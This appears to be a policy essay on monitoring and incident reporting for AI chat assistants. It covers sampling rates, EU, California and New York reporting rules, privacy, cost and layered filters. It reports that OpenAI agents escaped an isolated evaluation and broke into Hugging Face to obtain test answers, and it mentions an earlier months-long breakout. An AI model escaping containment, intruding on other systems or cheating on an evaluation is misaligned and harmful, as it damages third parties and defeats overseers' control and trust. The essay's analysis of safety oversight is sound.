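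An AI developer can intensify monitoring without relying on others to cooperate voluntarily. It could grade 12% of conversations for the first 30 days after each release and 1% afterward. In the example, the first 30 days would give a 95% chance of recording any behavior more common than 1 in 100 million, if a grader exists for it. If each version lasts 70 days, this schedule requires less than half as much grading as a constant 12%. The developer would need to restart the intensive period whenever it added a tool or opened the assistant to a new group of users.

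Registries follow a defined group of patients over time, so unlike spontaneous reports, they show how many people were exposed and what happened to them later. In 2007, Australia's joint replacement registry identified an unusually high rate of repeat surgery with the ASR, a metal hip implant. The manufacturer did not withdraw it in Australia until late 2009, or worldwide until August 2010.

The American registry for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy white blood cells, tied monitoring directly to a response. Pharmacists could dispense the drug only to registered patients with acceptable recent blood tests. In the first five years, 12 of about 99,500 patients died of the blood disorder, compared with about 149 expected from earlier rates. The comparison had no control group, so the registry may not explain the whole difference. The FDA dropped the requirement in 2025, partly because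 it made the drug harder to obtain.

A registry for a chat assistant might be a panel of 100,000 volunteers who answer questions about their health and relationships every few months. If each volunteer had one conversation a day, the panel would encounter the one-in-10-million behavior only about once every 100 days, so it would be useless for finding rare bad answers. It would suit slow and fairly common harms, such as growing dependence, which are hard to detect in conversation logs. The panel would also need a comparison group of people who use the assistant little or not at all, though people who choose heavy use may already differ from them.

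### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 73, one of two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it as an early warning system that should let authorities identify harmful patterns. Providers must report a serious incident within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 10 days if someone dies and 15 days otherwise.

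The EU has since postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, through an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The postponed rules include those defining which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 seems to have little to apply to before those dates. The Commission's guidance on plans for monitoring these systems after release is due in September 2027.

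The other duty, in Article 55, covers the most capable general-purpose models and matters more for chat assistants. Developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

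Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the code's requirements for finding and reporting incidents. Developers must watch news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. After their first report on an incident, developers must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

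California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of "frontier" models. Under the New York law, these are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

| | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
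| Status | Commission can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| First report due | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Main contents | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, cause and corrective action | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same four items as California |

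The California deadlines begin when the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. In the worked example with s at 1 in 1,000, the 15-day period might begin most of a year after release. A shorter deadline would not help the developer discover the incident sooner.

A breach in July 2026 tested how much the state laws cover. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of two models in an isolated environment, with the usual safety filters switched off. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how agents built on the models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face reported the attack.

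According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The California, New York and Illinois laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three apply only if harm has occurred, at minimum a bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this also demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that deciding whether an event meets these conditions may require the information that a report is supposed to provide.

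### The figures these reports leave out

To estimate a rate, a regulator needs to know how many conversations took place, how many the developer searched, how well the search works and how many cases it found. Neither the four items in a California or New York report nor the items listed for the EU code include these numbers. Without them, a regulator who reads a report of three incidents can't tell whether the model is very safe and the developer searched carefully, or the model is dangerous and the developer searched carelessly.

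Suppose two companies each handle 9 billion conversations in a quarter, and the one-in-10-million behavior occurs 900 times at each. Company A grades 12% of its conversations and records about 97 cases. Company B relies on complaints and records one. On raw counts, A looks almost 100 times worse. If A also reports that it searched 1.08 billion conversations with 90% sensitivity, the regulator can divide 97 by 972 million (90% of 1.08 billion) and estimate the true rate at about 1 in 10 million. B would have to report that it searched none, so the regulator would know not to infer a low rate from its single case.

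Reports of minor events are also missing. If the law requires a report only when someone is seriously hurt, and only 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers causes serious injury, the first report will come after about 1,000 such answers. As with user complaints, counting dangerous answers that hurt nobody would raise s.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes such near misses in its working definition of an incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* finds no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI. The Commission's reporting template includes the dates an incident started, ended and was detected. Those dates could eventually show how long detection takes, but the template doesn't formally define them, so "end" might mean the date of the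 repair or the date the harm stopped.

A quarterly table counting the bad answers from each model version would take less work and be more useful than separate reports on every bad answer, which would overwhelm any agency. Arnold and Llerena likewise favor periodic reports for events that don't need an urgent response, and would let companies combine and anonymize them. California could collect such a table through its Cal OES portal, which already accepts summaries of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers send these summaries every three months by default.

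Outsiders will see little of what the states collect. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Even the copies California shares with legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California must also produce an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information, first due on January 1, 2027. If the summary doesn't identify products, nobody can use it for disproportionality analysis.

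*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy. It says California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Adding exposure figures would be a small change to the reporting form, but collecting minor events would require a wider legal definition.

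### Privacy, cost, false alarms and incentives

Grading 12% of conversations means software examines 12 million a day, including people's medical, sexual and legal questions. Some users would object even if no employee read their conversations, and people who fear surveillance may stop asking for help they need. Removing names only partly protects users, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

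The number of conversations that people read is easier to reduce. At 99.9% specificity, a single grader would wrongly flag about 12,000 conversations a day. A second grader with independent errors would cut that to about 12, while s would fall only from 10.8% to 9.7%. Better graders therefore protect privacy and save work. A developer could also delete the text early and keep only counts by version, but then it could not search old conversations for a newly discovered flaw.

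Regulators don't need to collect the conversations. In the FDA's Sentinel system, partners keep their own health records, run the agency's analyses on them and return summary results. AI companies could run a shared set of graders on their own logs in the same way. The regulator would have to trust the companies to run the graders honestly or send an auditor to watch.

The computing cost looks modest for a large developer. At the price of Anthropic's 2024 run of Clio, processing 12 million conversations a day would cost about $5,900, or $2.1 million a year. A more careful grader might cost several times as much. Staff time is the larger expense. Checking 12,000 flags at two minutes each takes 400 hours a day, which would require 50 full-time reviewers. If the second grader shares many of the first one's errors, as in the earlier example, about 4,900 false alarms would remain, enough to occupy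 20 reviewers.

A small developer with 1 million conversations a day could grade 12% of them for about $59, but it would still wait around 300 days for a 95% chance of recording this behavior. Many small products run on a larger company's model, so combining their records would help detect flaws in that shared model, though not flaws in a product's own instructions or tools.

Incentives are the hardest of the four problems. A developer pays for monitoring, and the findings may bring bad press, lawsuits and new regulation. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to it. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but it can also make them reluctant to document it.

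The Commission tries to ease this conflict by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* casts doubt on whether that will hold in practice. Confidentiality also helps, but it reduces outside scrutiny. Neither measure gives a company a reason to look harder for incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may skip a risk assessment or do it badly if the duty to report arises only from that assessment and nothing sets a minimum standard for it.

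A law could instead require companies to do a minimum amount of searching and to publish how much they searched and what they found. Company B would no longer gain by not searching. Auditors could plant cases to test whether the search finds them. Companies would still have some discretion over which behaviors to look for, so a regulator would need to set part of the list. A public system that aggregates reports from individuals could add behaviors that neither the companies nor the regulator had thought of.

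### When one occurrence is too many

All these measures allow some harm before a flaw is found. Even if s were 1, the behavior would have to occur once to be recorded. One occurrence is a good result for a bad medical answer that a user may well ignore, but a disaster for an event that could kill thousands of people, even if the flaw is repaired the next day.

Suppose society will accept at most a 1% chance of such an event in a year. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day handles 36.5 billion a year, so the event's rate must be below about 1 in 3.65 trillion conversations. By the rule of three, confirming this would take about 11 trillion conversations without the event, or 300 years of public use at that volume. Counting events in testing or surveillance therefore can't establish a rate that low.

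Developers need safeguards that act before harm occurs, such as training the model to refuse, screening prompts and replies in real time, and limiting access to dangerous abilities. Suppose a model that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce a catastrophic answer once in 10 million conversations, or 3,650 times a year. A filter that stops 99.9% of those answers would let through about four a year. A second filter that was equally effective, and whose errors were independent of the first's, would reduce that to about one every 270 years. But if the second filter stopped only half of what the first one missed, about two a year would remain.

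Testers can use a few thousand artificial examples to measure how often each filter fails, which is far easier than measuring the final rate. Establishing whether the filters fail on the same cases is much harder, especially against people trying to defeat both. Barriers outside the AI system, such as controls on dangerous materials, are less likely to share a weakness with the filters.

Monitoring still helps here because near misses are much more common than disasters. In this example, the first filter would stop about ten catastrophic answers a day, and a sudden rise in that number would give staff an early warning. Each answer that the first filter misses and the second catches would also be evidence of how often the first one fails. Staff would learn nothing from these counts about an attack that neither filter recognizes.

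Exposure during internal use matters as well as exposure to the public. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, so releasing the model to fewer users would not have prevented it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents came before the hack. Closer monitoring of those agents might have revealed the danger before they reached another company's systems. OpenAI has since asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation as well.
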